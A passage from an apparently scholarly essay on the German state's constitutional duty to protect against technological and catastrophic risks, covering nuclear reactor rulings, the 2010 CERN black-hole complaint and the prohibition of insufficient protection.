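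For the breeder, the two groups differed mainly over the emergency shutdown. The SNR 300 had two shutdown systems of different design, and GRS considered it very unlikely that both would fail together. FGSB replied that the methods for estimating common-mode failures were not ready for use and that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 or more. GRS put the yearly probability of the accident that both groups considered the main route to core destruction at 1.2 in a million, and FGSB put it at 15 in a million.

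GRS and FGSB disagreed even more about the worst accident, an explosion that would blow off the reactor's lid and throw fuel into the outer containment. GRS asked international experts how often the destruction of the core would cause one. They estimated 0.3 per cent of cases, which put the probability of such an explosion at roughly one in 100 million per year. FGSB called the figure speculative and refused to offer its own. It held that an explosion had to be expected whenever the core was destroyed, so its only comparable number was one in 100,000 per year, about a thousand times higher.

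The majority dismissed FGSB's results as scientifically untenable and recommended letting the reactor start. Several majority members said FGSB had confused the radius of plutonium particles with their diameter and had multiplied the accepted figure for absorption through the gut by ten. But Birkhofer sat on the commission and voted with the majority, which relied on his own study. The five dissenting members pointed out that GRS had analysed an improved version of the reactor, not the one then going through licensing. Neither study had calculated the effects of sabotage or war, so the minority considered the probability of an accident essentially unknown and gave more weight to the maximum damage.

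At least one court, the higher administrative court in Mannheim, had already used such figures in its March 1982 ruling on a planned reactor at Wyhl, on the Upper Rhine. According to the Deutscher Bundestag report, the judges compared the risk of dying in a reactor accident with that of being killed by lightning, 0.6 per million people a year, and found the reactor risk reasonable to bear. They relied on the order of magnitude more than on the exact results. They also noted that parliament had known of the Risk Study and had taken no steps to close the plants.

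### Wyhl and the executive's responsibility

In the Wyhl case, two courts reached opposite decisions on the same reactor design. The administrative court in Freiburg annulled the first partial licence in 1977 because the plans included no protection against the reactor's pressure vessel bursting. Lawrence classes this as a demand for absolute safety. The Mannheim court reversed the decision, and the neighbours appealed to the Federal Administrative Court, Germany's highest court for disputes with public authorities.

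In its judgment of 19 December 1985 (BVerwGE 72, 300), the Federal Administrative Court rejected the appeal but interpreted precaution broadly. The authority must consider dangers in the sense of police law and also possible harm that nobody can rule out because science can neither confirm nor deny a causal link. The judges called this a suspected danger, or a "potential for concern" (*Besorgnispotential*). The authority must also look beyond engineering experience and take purely theoretical considerations and calculations into account where gaps in knowledge remain.

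This means the state must deal with much of the risk that is scientifically uncertain. A possible harm no longer counts as residual risk just because the causal link is unknown. A neighbour can point to a serious hypothesis and expect the authority to examine it, even if no accident has confirmed it.

The same judgment made it harder to win such a case. The Federal Administrative Court held that the executive is responsible for investigating and assessing risks, including choosing between competing scientific views. Courts may check whether the executive gathered enough information, considered the tenable opinions and made sufficiently cautious assumptions, but they may not replace its assessment with their own. The Constitutional Court had raised the possibility of such limited review in Kalkar, and an administrative court in Schleswig had practised similar restraint in a case about the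 Brokdorf reactor.

There are good reasons for this restraint. Judges cannot test scientific claims themselves, and a trial with two opposing experts is a poor way to settle a question that divides a whole discipline. But Benda had argued in 1981 that if courts are to check procedure instead of substance, the legislator must first regulate how the expert bodies that write safety standards are composed and how they work, with room for minority opinions. Until then, he thought, it would be constitutionally unsatisfactory to bind courts fully to those standards. His concern also applies to Wyhl, because a court that defers to an authority in effect also defers to the experts the authority has chosen.

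The operator never built the Wyhl plant.

### Mobile phone masts and hypothetical risk

The duty to protect does not require the state to act on every scientific suspicion. In an order of 28 February 2002, a chamber of the Federal Constitutional Court refused to admit a complaint about a mobile phone mast near the complainant's home. The federal government had set limits for electromagnetic fields in 1996, mainly to keep them from heating body tissue. The complainant argued that weaker fields could harm health in other ways and that the lower courts should have taken expert evidence.

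The chamber held that the state has no duty to take precautions against purely hypothetical dangers. A court could object to the limits only if they were evidently inadequate to protect health, which nobody could show as long as there was no reliable evidence that lower limits were necessary. Whether to take precautions despite this uncertainty was a political decision. The government still had to follow the research and adjust the limits if new findings required it. The chamber saw little use in taking evidence about individual studies in a lawsuit, because the risk could be assessed only from the research as a whole.

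In Wyhl, a mere suspicion was enough to require precaution because the judges were interpreting section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act, in which parliament had demanded precautions according to the latest science. In 2002 the question was what the Basic Law requires of the government without such a statute, which is much less. The possible harm also differed. Under Kalkar, a lower probability of harm can trigger the duty when the consequences are graver, and nobody in the mobile phone case was predicting a catastrophe.

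Under the order, people at risk need reliable findings to win, but a new technology may spread long before those findings exist. Until then, their main protection is the state's duty to follow research, and a chamber order gives them few means of enforcing it.

### Terrorist attacks on nuclear waste stores

The majority of the 1982 inquiry explained that analysts can estimate whether a nuclear power station's barriers would withstand a terrorist attack, but not how often someone will attempt one, because an attack is a deliberate act and not a random event. The majority added that there had been no serious attacks on operating nuclear power stations and that nothing pointed to a particular risk. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made that reassurance much weaker.

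In 2003 the Federal Office for Radiation Protection licensed a store for spent fuel next to the Brunsbüttel power station. A neighbour sued, arguing that the store lacked protection against a deliberate airliner crash and armour-piercing weapons. The higher administrative court in Schleswig dismissed the claim, holding that the statutory requirement of protection against interference by third parties served the general public and that an individual could not rely on it.

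The Federal Administrative Court overturned that decision on 10 April 2008. It held that the requirement also protects people who live near the store, and that such attacks do not automatically belong to residual risk. Under Wyhl, the authority was still responsible for assessing them. But it could no longer defeat a neighbour's claim by pointing out that terrorists, not the operator, would cause the harm.

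The case went back to Schleswig, and in 2013 the court there revoked the licence because the authority had not properly investigated and assessed the possible attacks. Among other things, the authority had left the Airbus A380 out of its analysis. The judgment became final in 2015. The neighbour won without anyone calculating the probability of an attack. This is the clearest success for the approach that began with Wyhl, because the court found that the authority had not done the work needed to decide how much risk was acceptable, and did not decide that question itself.

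### When the state wants to prevent more

In two later judgments, the Federal Constitutional Court considered the opposite complaint: users of a technology argued that the risks were too small or too uncertain to justify the state's restrictions on them.

The government of Saxony-Anhalt challenged parts of the Genetic Engineering Act that imposed burdens on farmers who grew genetically modified crops. The Act listed their fields in a public register, required them to take special care in handling the crops, and applied stricter liability rules if their plants spread to a neighbour's land. The government argued, among other things, that no one had demonstrated a particular danger from approved crops.

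On 24 November 2010 the Court upheld the genetic engineering rules (BVerfGE 128, 1). Genetic engineering alters the basic structures of life, and modified organisms may be difficult or impossible to recall once they have spread. Because science had not settled the long-term effects, the legislature had a special duty of care, a phrase that later became important in climate law. The legislature could assume a general "basic risk" without empirical proof that the organisms were dangerous. The 2010 judgment therefore allows the state to act on an unproven risk, although the 2002 order does not require it to.

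The phase-out judgment of 6 December 2016 (BVerfGE 143, 246) concerned a risk that parliament had long accepted. In 2002 parliament had limited the amount of electricity each nuclear power station could still produce. In late 2010 it extended the plants' operating lives by an average of twelve years. The Fukushima accident in Japan followed a few months later, and by the summer of 2011 parliament had withdrawn the extension and set closing dates for all plants, the last at the end of 2022. The operators E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall complained that this violated their property rights. They argued that German reactors were no more dangerous than before and that the government's own reactor safety commission had found no new risk.

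The Court accepted that there were no new findings about the German plants but held that parliament could still take Fukushima as a reason to speed up the phase-out. Whether a country tolerates a high-risk technology depends largely on a political assessment, including public acceptance, and an event may change that assessment without revealing any new danger. The companies won on narrower points. Parliament had to compensate them for certain investments made in reliance on the extension, and it had to compensate RWE and Vattenfall for electricity allowances from 2002 that they could no longer use within their own groups.

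The judgment partly answers the objection about consent. If the public's tolerance is part of what justifies a residual risk, parliament can withdraw that tolerance by passing a new law. This helps a majority that has changed its mind more than it helps a single neighbour, who still cannot demand the change in court. If the state first encouraged investment in the risky technology, it may also have to compensate some of those who relied on that encouragement.

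### An illustration with expected deaths

None of these decisions gives a formula. A simple one would allow every accident the same number of expected deaths a year. The following calculation is only an illustration, and no court has adopted it.

Suppose the state tolerates the risk of the accident in the Kalkar example. The accident has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year and would kill 10,000 people, so the expected loss is 0.01 deaths a year.

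Now take a harm that would kill 83 million people, roughly the population of Germany. For the same expected loss, its probability could be no higher than

0.01 ÷ 83,000,000 ≈ 0.00000000012,

or about 1.2 in ten billion a year. That is one event in roughly eight billion years, longer than the Earth has existed.

This limit may still be too lenient. The minority in the 1982 inquiry noted that insurers can treat one accident with a hundred deaths like a hundred accidents with one death each only as long as no single disaster can ruin them. A country that loses 10,000 people still has hospitals, courts and a population that can rebuild, but if everybody dies, nobody is left to rebuild and no future generations will be born. If a legislator therefore wanted the tolerated probability to fall with the square of the number of deaths, the limit would be about 1.5 in 100 trillion a year, some 8,000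 times lower.

A total of expected deaths can also obscure the accidents that people fear most. In the GRS study of the breeder, 98 per cent of expected cancer deaths came from a failure to cool the spent-fuel store, and the destruction of the core contributed very little. A regulator who looked only at the total would work on cooling the store and might neglect the risk of a core explosion.

Like the Kalkar ruling, the limit does not account for how risks add up across many installations. Lawrence reports criticism that authorities and courts examine nuclear plants individually and so overlook the total risk, although nuclear power's share of the public electricity supply rose from about 9 per cent in 1975 to 36 per cent in 1985.

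The choice between measuring risk to the individual and risk to the whole population matters just as much. The Mannheim court compared the risk to an individual with the risk of being struck by lightning. If an event that would kill the whole population had a probability of 0.6 in a million a year, each person's risk would be no greater than that from lightning, but the expected loss would be about 50 deaths a year, 5,000 times the limit in the example. Which measure the constitution requires was already in dispute when Murswiek wrote. The duty to protect is owed to individuals, which favours measuring individual risk, but a test that treats scattered deaths and the end of a nation alike omits something most people would consider essential.

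The rule of equal expected deaths may be too strict in other respects. It ignores a technology's benefits, so a power station that caused 0.02 expected deaths a year would fail the test even if it replaced a coal plant whose smoke killed ten people a year. No operating record or experiment could confirm a probability of 1.2 in ten billion. An authority that insisted on proof would have to ban almost any technology for which someone could describe a path to national catastrophe, and would be repeating the demand for certainty that the Court rejected in Kalkar.

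Accepting a calculated figure without proof is no safer. Suppose analysts report a probability below the limit, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that they missed something and the true probability is one in a million a year. That chance alone adds a risk of one in a billion a year, eight times the permitted risk. An error of that size is plausible, since GRS and FGSB disagreed by a factor of about a thousand over a reactor whose design both had studied.

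## What does the duty require when the feared harm is the end of the world?

On 18 February 2010, a chamber of the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear a complaint that a particle collider near Geneva might destroy the Earth (2 BvR 2502/08). The three judges held that science must practically exclude a disaster on that scale before the state may accept the risk. But they also held that anyone who warns of such a disaster has to explain coherently how it could happen, and the complainant had not done so.

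### The complaint

The full text of the Federal Constitutional Court's order (BVerfG, 2010) describes the complainant as a German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research. Germany and 19 other states supported CERN at the time. CERN is immune from the courts of its member states, so she asked the German courts to make the federal government act through CERN's council, where national delegates usually decide by simple majority.

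CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) collides two beams of protons travelling in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre tunnel. It had started at about 2 trillion electronvolts (TeV), and CERN planned to go up to 14 TeV. Under one theory of gravity, such collisions could create miniature black holes, which might draw in the matter around them and grow. The complainant feared that, in the worst case, the Earth had less than five years left. She wanted Germany to press for the collider to be limited to the energies of older accelerators, at least until somebody had refuted the warning empirically.

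The administrative court in Cologne rejected her application for an interim order on 8 September 2008, and the Higher Administrative Court in Münster rejected her appeal later that year. Both courts considered the harm too unlikely and found that the government had overlooked no relevant scenario in assessing the risk. Lübbert (2008), a physicist in parliament's research service, had also examined the possible danger from black holes in *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN*, which he revised three days before the Cologne decision.

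The chamber did not require her to wait for a full trial, because the collider would have reached the energy she feared before any final judgment. If she was right, a later ruling could not have helped her.

### Why physicists considered the collider safe

Physicists expected any miniature black hole to evaporate almost at once by emitting particles, a process known as Hawking radiation. No experiment had detected this radiation directly, so they also needed an argument that would hold if the black holes were stable.

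Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, CERN's safety report, took theirs from cosmic rays, the particles that constantly strike the Earth from space. A cosmic-ray proton needs an energy of 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match an LHC collision, because it hits a target at rest. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ particles of at least that energy strike each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth has a surface of 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and has existed for 4.5 billion years, or 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, which gives

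5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5 × 10¹⁸ × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 3.5 × 10²² impacts.

Each of the LHC's two main detectors would record about 10¹⁷ collisions over its planned life. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of roughly 100,000 LHC programmes, and the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area, has survived about a billion.

The safety report acknowledged a weakness in the comparison. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move very fast and might fly straight through the Earth, but two protons colliding head-on could produce a slow one. This difference doesn't matter for electrically charged black holes, because electromagnetic forces would stop even the fast ones inside the Earth or the Sun. The weakness therefore matters only for black holes that are both stable and neutral. Physicists considered this combination implausible, because the process that would neutralise a black hole depends on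 much the same principles as Hawking radiation.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, assessed the risk from neutral black holes by considering white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser than the Earth. They assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside a dense star. The outcome depends on the distance at which gravity would change from its familiar form to one shaped by extra dimensions of space. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly to harm the Earth during the Sun's lifetime. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that destroyed stars known to be at least a billion years old. The ranges overlap, so at least one argument applies whatever the distance.

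### The standard for catastrophic harm

The chamber set out the law in paragraphs 10 to 22 of the BVerfG order. It first said that the right to life and physical integrity does not entitle anyone to demand that the state exclude every conceivable risk or empirically refute every warning of possible harm (paragraph 10).

Paragraph 11 repeats the usual test, under which the state breaches its duty to protect only if it does nothing or if its measures are clearly inadequate. Where reliable knowledge is lacking, courts do not have to help unproven theories prevail. But officials who act on uncertain forecasts have a greater responsibility, especially in scientifically unexplored territory, and they must gather information as broadly as possible.

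In paragraph 12 the chamber reasoned, as in Kalkar, that the graver the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If many people could suffer serious harm, an early sign of it is enough in principle to require action. A scientific project that might cause a disaster of "apocalyptic" proportions is acceptable only if such a disaster is practically excluded under the state of science and technology.

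The words "practically excluded" come from the Kalkar ruling, where they described what the Atomic Energy Act required of a reactor operator. No comparable statute governed the collider, so the chamber took the standard directly from the Basic Law. But in the mobile phone case of 2002, the Basic Law alone had required very little. The scale of the feared harm most likely explains the difference.

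Paragraph 13 distinguishes three situations:

| State of knowledge | What the state must do |
|---|---|
| Reasonable doubts about possible harm, within scientific premises that currently count as secure | Make every effort to recognise dangers early, so that it can counter them |
| A comprehensible possibility of catastrophic or apocalyptic harm, which scientists discuss or at least cannot completely exclude | Take suitable precautions, or refrain from the activity if the state itself takes part in creating the risk |
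| A hypothetical causal chain beyond reasonable doubt of this kind | Nothing further, because this is residual risk |

The middle row contains the strictest duty in the order. The chamber did not define what counts as taking part. Germany may have qualified because it helped to fund and govern CERN, but in paragraph 27 the chamber left open whether the duty to protect applies at all when the alleged danger comes from an international organisation to which Germany belongs.

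The state may accept unavoidable residual risk when it supports research, which Article 5(3) of the Basic Law protects (paragraph 14). Otherwise, large experiments at the limits of current knowledge would be nearly impossible, since nobody can rule out every surprise. But the authorities must use the available sources of knowledge and have experts evaluate the risk. If they have done this responsibly, the courts defer to their assessment.

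### Which warnings count

Under paragraphs 15 and 16, a complainant must first show that a danger exists. Isolated warnings do not oblige the state to investigate them more closely, let alone disprove them. The chamber reasoned that officials could otherwise no longer tell relevant warnings from "irrelevant hypothetical prophecies".

The chamber did not say how many scientists must share a warning before it is no longer isolated. The number alone would be a poor test, because when someone first notices a real danger, no one else has seen it yet. Paragraph 13 also refers to possibilities that are comprehensible and that experts cannot exclude, which suggests that one well-argued paper should count for more than a long list of worried signatories.

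The complainant objected that the government had simply adopted the majority view of the collider's safety, which she thought played down the danger. The chamber answered (paragraphs 17 to 22), as the Federal Administrative Court had in Wyhl, that weighing competing scientific views is the executive's task. The government does not have to follow every tenable view and may rely on established knowledge. According to the documents before the chamber, even the scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. These models depended on many uncertain premises, which most of the scientists who had studied the question ruled out.

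This part of the order is hard to reconcile with paragraph 13. If the state must act on a catastrophe that experts "cannot completely exclude", it seems odd that it need not act on an unrefuted model of one. The best explanation is that the possibility must arise within accepted science. A danger that follows from established theory would then be a serious possibility even if it were very unlikely, but a model that needs several unsupported assumptions would not become one just because nobody has disproved it. The court does not say this explicitly, and a future complainant could fairly argue about where accepted science ends in a young field.

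### Why she lost

The complainant had tried to make the state prove that the collider was safe. The chamber held that she could not substantiate a warning by challenging officials to refute it, and that general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough either. To raise reasonable doubt, a complainant must engage with the counterarguments at least to some extent, at an adequate scientific level. She had put forward supporting ideas such as "atto-quasar" and "superfluidity", but by her own account nobody had yet published them or worked them out even in outline. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*, a news report of March 2010, quoted the Court as finding her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about".

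The chamber also worried that people could stop any research project they disliked by inventing a chain of events, specific to that experiment, that nobody could test independently.

Kalkar had left open whether the threshold of practical reason moves with the scale of the harm, and the order gives a partial answer. A greater harm lowers the probability needed to trigger the state's duty, but the complainant must still explain coherently what would cause the harm. This requirement is sensible because without it, the most extreme prediction would always have the strongest claim to protection.

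The chamber used the same point to distinguish the collider case from the two nuclear rulings, Kalkar and Mülheim-Kärlich. Everyone in those cases agreed that a reactor contains deadly radioactivity and argued only about whether engineers could control it. In the collider case, the parties disputed whether there was any danger at all. People who warn about an unfamiliar technology therefore have more to prove than the farmer at Kalkar did.

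### How much authority the order has

A refusal to hear a complaint is a weak precedent. The chamber said the case had no fundamental constitutional importance because the two nuclear rulings had already settled the standards. But neither ruling dealt with the end of the world, and the order cites no earlier decision for the duty to refrain from an activity that might cause a catastrophe.

The chamber did not need that duty to decide the case either. The complaint failed because it gave no coherent account of a danger, and it would have failed under a more lenient standard too. A senate could therefore narrow or drop the passage without departing from any senate decision. The requirement of practical exclusion has stronger authority, since its wording and much of its reasoning come from Kalkar. The rule that a complainant must substantiate the danger has the strongest authority of the three,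 because the result depended on it.

### Safety assurances from interested scientists

The order lets a government rely on the scientific majority, but it does not address the possibility that most of the experts want the experiment to go ahead. The American law professor Eric Johnson made this problem the centre of his work on the collider.

Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, argued that judges should neither refuse to hear such cases nor stop every experiment they do not understand. Refusing would leave nobody outside the scientific community to review its decisions, and stopping every such experiment would let any objector manipulate the courts. Cost-benefit analysis did not help him much, because the loss of the Earth came to zero, 30 quadrillion dollars or 3.87 septillion dollars, depending on how he valued present and future lives.

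Johnson proposed that judges ask how likely the scientists are to be wrong, rather than assess the physics themselves. They would look for four sources of error: unsettled theory, mistakes in the particular study, unintentional misjudgement through groupthink or similar effects, and self-interest. Judges can investigate these through documents and witnesses. He modelled this approach on the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which found that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the piece of foam that struck the shuttle.

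Johnson found reasons for concern at CERN under several of these headings. In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make black holes. By 2001 theorists had shown that the LHC might make them if space has extra dimensions. A CERN study group answered in 2003 that the black holes would evaporate, but a year later a respected physicist questioned the theory of evaporation. The argument from dense stars followed in 2008. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains that this argument had to be so elaborate because the strong magnetic fields of neutron stars can slow cosmic rays too much for a fair comparison with the LHC, and only some white dwarfs are suitable.

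In a later chapter, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson (2017) added that disinterested experts hardly exist in this field, since half the world's particle physicists come to CERN for their research. He wrote that all five members of the 2008 safety group belonged to CERN's theory division, but the group's report lists four there and one at an institute in Moscow. This weakens his point only slightly. Steven Giddings, who co-wrote the study of dense stars, was not a CERN employee but already had approval for a visiting position.

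Johnson also distrusted very small probabilities. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote that study, had said that if dangerous black holes were possible, the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived was below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and as with the reactor estimates, the chance of an error in the argument can be far larger than the calculated risk.

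For lack of anything better, Johnson borrowed error rates from other fields, including research that found flawed statistics in one in ten articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. The comparison is loose, because a faulty statistic in a medical article does not usually reverse its conclusion, and the safety case had several independent parts. Johnson also exaggerated when he wrote that CERN had abandoned the argument from Hawking radiation. The 2008 report still relied on it and added a second argument in case it failed. Giddings, who helped write the safety case, was also one of the theorists who had first shown that the LHC might produce black holes, so he had been willing to publish an inconvenient result.

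Johnson also suggested comparing what scientists say about their own experiments with what they say elsewhere. The physicist Lisa Randall considered the risk from LHC black holes "essentially nonexistent" but warned, when discussing the financial crisis, that experts overlook unlikely events and have conflicts of interest. A judge might find the contrast revealing, but it could also be reasonable, since physical laws have a better record of prediction than models of the mortgage market.

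Johnson called himself agnostic and did not conclude that anyone should stop the LHC. He wanted a judge to decide after hearing evidence from both sides.

### Can a court avoid the science?

*Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) collected replies from physicists. John Ellis, a CERN theorist and member of the 2008 safety group, did not see how a court could avoid asking whether the science is right. Don Lincoln of Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory, thought that judges would have to understand the research fully and that adversarial trials can give unsupported arguments too much weight. CERN's spokesman pointed to peer review of the safety study and to a policy committee of outside scientists.

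Ellis has a point, because a biased group can still be right, and a judge cannot determine from evidence about its culture whether a black hole would grow. But Johnson's method can help a judge decide how far to trust an assurance they cannot check. Ellis himself gave Johnson material for this when he called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion" with no scientific motivation, although he added that the community was entitled to see CERN demonstrate its case.

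German courts already avoid part of this dispute by leaving the scientific assessment to the executive. The duty to gather information broadly could support some of Johnson's questions, such as whether officials consulted anyone without a stake in the project. The chamber did not ask them. It dismissed the objection that the government had adopted the majority view without testing it, and so did not examine whether the experts were independent. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent proposed that independent experts assess the risk before anyone builds the machine, which would reduce the problem. Johnson thought his own approach would also suit nanotechnology, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence.

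### The full lawsuit in Cologne and Münster

The 2010 order ended only the attempt to get interim relief. In early 2011 the administrative court in Cologne heard the case for three hours, with the German critic Otto Rössler on one side and two scientists for CERN on the other. The court dismissed the claim because the alleged dangers were still only theoretical. According to *German Court Calls for Collider Safety Conference*, by the campaign group LHC Safety Review, the presiding judge also said that it should be possible to discuss the two safety reports at a conference. The group presented this as a call for government action, but the words it quoted are only a suggestion. The complainant's lawyer responded to the judgment by saying that the safety reports also relied on mere theories. Some of CERN's arguments do, but the continued existence of old, dense stars is an observation.

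In October 2012 the Higher Administrative Court in Münster, which had referred the Kalkar case to Karlsruhe 35 years earlier, rejected her claim. AFP's *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012) quotes the court's central finding: "Objectively, there is no evidence to doubt the correctness of these safety reports". The court thus accepted the 2003 and 2008 reports as sufficient, although CERN had commissioned both.

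By then the collider had been running for more than two years. Pappas reported in *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* that the fears had faded because nothing had happened. That was good evidence against a rapid catastrophe at the energies used so far, up to 8 TeV, but much weaker evidence against a black hole that needed hundreds of thousands of years to grow. The case for the collider's safety therefore still depended on the evidence from stars.

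## When does the state protect too little?

German constitutional law requires the state to provide a minimum level of protection, a rule known as the prohibition of insufficient protection (*Untermaßverbot*). In practice, the Federal Constitutional Court finds a breach only if the state has taken no measures at all, if its measures are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if they fall significantly short of the goal. The case of the woman who feared the collider failed before this test, because she had not shown a danger. Most people who do show a danger still lose, because the state can nearly always point to something it has done.

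### A lower limit to match the upper one

German courts have long applied an upper limit to state action, the ban on excessive interference (*Übermaßverbot*), which largely coincides with the principle of proportionality. A measure that restricts a fundamental right must pursue a legitimate aim, help to achieve it, be the mildest of the equally effective options, and impose a burden that is reasonable given the benefit. A motorist can use these requirements to challenge a speed limit, but they do not help a pedestrian who wants a lower limit, because the state has not restricted her rights by leaving the limit where it is.

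The legal scholar Gunnar Folke Schuppert proposed a counterpart for her situation in 1980, in a study of how far a constitutional court may go in interpreting the constitution. Claus-Wilhelm Canaris, a scholar of private law, developed the idea in 1984 out of an interest in disputes between private parties, where a court that protects one side restricts the other. The restricted side can object that the law goes too far, and the protected side that it does not go far enough. Canaris thought the legislature usually has considerable room between these two limits.

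### Aircraft noise and chemical weapons

The Court developed its test for a breach before it adopted the scholars' term. In 1981 it decided a complaint by people living near Düsseldorf airport (BVerfGE 56, 54), who argued that parliament should have improved the law as aircraft noise increased. As in Kalkar, the Court accepted that new circumstances can oblige parliament to correct a statute. But it held that courts could intervene only if parliament had evidently breached this duty.

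The court found no such breach. Gerhardt explains that the justices pointed to the measures the authorities had taken since the early 1970s and to their existing powers to ban take-offs and landings at night and to require noise-reducing installations for ground operations. If the administration can protect people under existing law, those people have no claim against parliament and must challenge the administration's failure to act.

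The chemical weapons order of 1987 (BVerfGE 77, 170) concerned weapons that American forces stored in West Germany. The Court distinguished the decision to station the weapons from the duty to store them safely, and held that the right to life applied at least to their safe storage. Even so, parliament and government had wide latitude, which left them room to consider competing public and private interests. The complainants had to show that the state had taken no protective measures or that its measures were evidently inadequate.

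The complainants lost. People who live near a military depot can hardly meet such a test, since they seldom know what safety measures exist.

### The stricter review of 1993

After reunification, parliament replaced the different abortion laws of East and West Germany with a 1992 act. Under it, an abortion in the first twelve weeks was not unlawful if the woman had attended counselling. On 28 May 1993 the Second Senate accepted that the state could rely on counselling instead of punishment in early pregnancy (BVerfGE 88, 203). But it struck down important parts of the act because it held that the law could not declare these abortions lawful without a recognised justification, and that the counselling rules did too little to protect the unborn.

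In this judgment the Court adopted the prohibition of insufficient protection. Parliament still chooses the means, but the protection must be effective, and it must be appropriate given the conflicting interests. Parliament also has to investigate the facts carefully and base its measures on tenable assessments. A scheme can therefore be unconstitutional because parliament had no adequate grounds for believing it would work.

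The Court reviewed the law much more closely than in the noise and weapons cases. According to Gerhardt, it justified this closer review by the high constitutional rank of the interests of the unborn and of the woman. The Court also relied more heavily on human dignity than it had in 1975 and held that the unborn have their own right to life, a question the 1975 judgment had left open.

Chemical weapons also threaten life, so the rank of the interest cannot fully explain the difference. A 1979 judgment on employees' participation in company decisions offers a better explanation. Gerhardt uses it to describe how closely the Court checks parliament's predictions, which depends on the subject, how reliably parliament can judge the situation, and how important the interests are. The Court may look only for evident errors, ask whether an assessment is tenable, or examine its content intensively.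 In the abortion case, the justices believed that each termination ended a protected life. An accident at a weapons depot was uncertain, and the weapons were part of Germany's defence policy, where courts are usually reluctant to intervene.

### Does the prohibition add anything to proportionality?

The 1993 judgment started a dispute about whether the new ban on insufficient protection was necessary. The legal scholar Karl-Eberhard Hain argued that it coincided with the ban on excessive interference. He reasoned that the state must provide effective protection, but proportionality allows it to use only the mildest measure that does so. The minimum protection required would then also be the maximum allowed, so parliament would have no room between the two limits and the new ban would be superfluous.

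Johannes Dietlein, another scholar of the duty to protect, replied that proportionality tests whether the means go too far for the aim parliament has chosen, while the prohibition of insufficient protection tests whether the aim itself is high enough.

Suppose drunk drivers kill 1,000 people a year and the constitution requires the state to prevent at least half of those deaths. Three possible alcohol limits would save 500, 700 and 900 people, and each stricter limit would restrict drivers more. Parliament could choose any of them if no milder rule would save as many people and the burden on drivers was reasonable. A rule that saved only 200 would satisfy the drivers' right to proportionality but would provide too little protection. Hain's argument works only if the constitution fixes exactly one level of protection, so that parliament may never aim higher.

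Dietlein's position is stronger still if parliament does nothing, because a proportionality test then has no restriction to examine, although people may be dying. A law can also violate both limits at once, for instance by banning a harmless kind of driving without making the roads safer.

Hain was right, though, that the two tests share much of their method. The Court determines the minimum by weighing the same conflicting interests it considers at the last stage of the proportionality test. The prohibition gives people at risk a separate objection, but it does not specify where the minimum lies. Bull (2024), in *Dilemmata der Grundrechtsdogmatik*, makes a related criticism of the Court's case law on fundamental rights as a whole. He argues that individual decisions have shaped this case law in ways nobody could have predicted from established doctrine alone. He considers the theory of a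 constitutional "value system" outdated but sees no way to avoid weighing competing interests.

Sometimes the upper limit rules out a measure that might save lives. In 2006 the Court struck down a power to shoot down a hijacked airliner that terrorists intended to use as a weapon (BVerfGE 115, 118). The state's duty to protect people on the ground did not allow it to deliberately kill innocent passengers, even if doing so would save more people than it killed.

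### The current test and the reasons for deference

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 26 July 2016* (2016) sets out the current test in full. The Court can find a breach if protection is missing, if it is evidently inadequate, or if it falls significantly short of the required aim. The Court used the same test in its 2021 climate ruling.

The third alternative is the most useful to a claimant because it can apply even to a scheme that does some good. It comes closest to the minimum the Court set in 1993, but the Court has not adopted the stricter review it used that year as its general approach. Under its standard formula, parliament does not have to show that its predictions are tenable.

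The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 8 June 2021* (2021) gives much the same reason for the Court's restraint as the two dissenting justices gave in the 1975 abortion case. The state can fulfil a duty to protect in many ways, and parliament has to design a scheme that takes account of conflicting public and private interests.

This is a good reason to let parliament choose between several effective schemes, but a weaker reason to accept one that protects people poorly. A company that objects to a safety rule can demand a full proportionality test, while the people the rule protects win only if its shortcomings are severe. The same uncertainty about the facts can therefore help the state when the people at risk challenge a rule and hurt it when a company does.

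*State Handling of Zero-Day-Vulnerabilities and Spyware* (Wischmeyer and Friedl, 2026), a legal opinion published by the German civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, argues that the constitution can oblige parliament to do more than a court is prepared to enforce. A complaint may therefore fail even though parliament has not done its duty. The distinction is sound, but it does little for someone who needs protection now, because parliament then has to judge its own performance.

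### A patient whom nobody could treat

The 2016 case concerned a 63-year-old woman with schizoaffective psychosis and breast cancer. A court had appointed a custodian to make medical decisions for her. She was too weak to walk or move her wheelchair, but she could still express her wishes, and she repeatedly told a judge that she wanted neither surgery nor chemotherapy. The custodian asked the courts to authorise treatment anyway, because her mental illness prevented her from making a free decision.

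The Civil Code allowed doctors to treat such a patient against her will only if she was confined in an institution. A court could order confinement only if it was necessary to keep her there, so the law would have allowed the treatment if she had been able to walk out of the hospital. Because she could not leave, the court could not confine her and doctors could not treat her.

The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, suspected that the provision violated the right to equality and referred it to the Constitutional Court. The Constitutional Court instead based its decision on the duty to protect (BVerfGE 142, 313). The woman died during the proceedings, but the court continued them because the question was important beyond her case.

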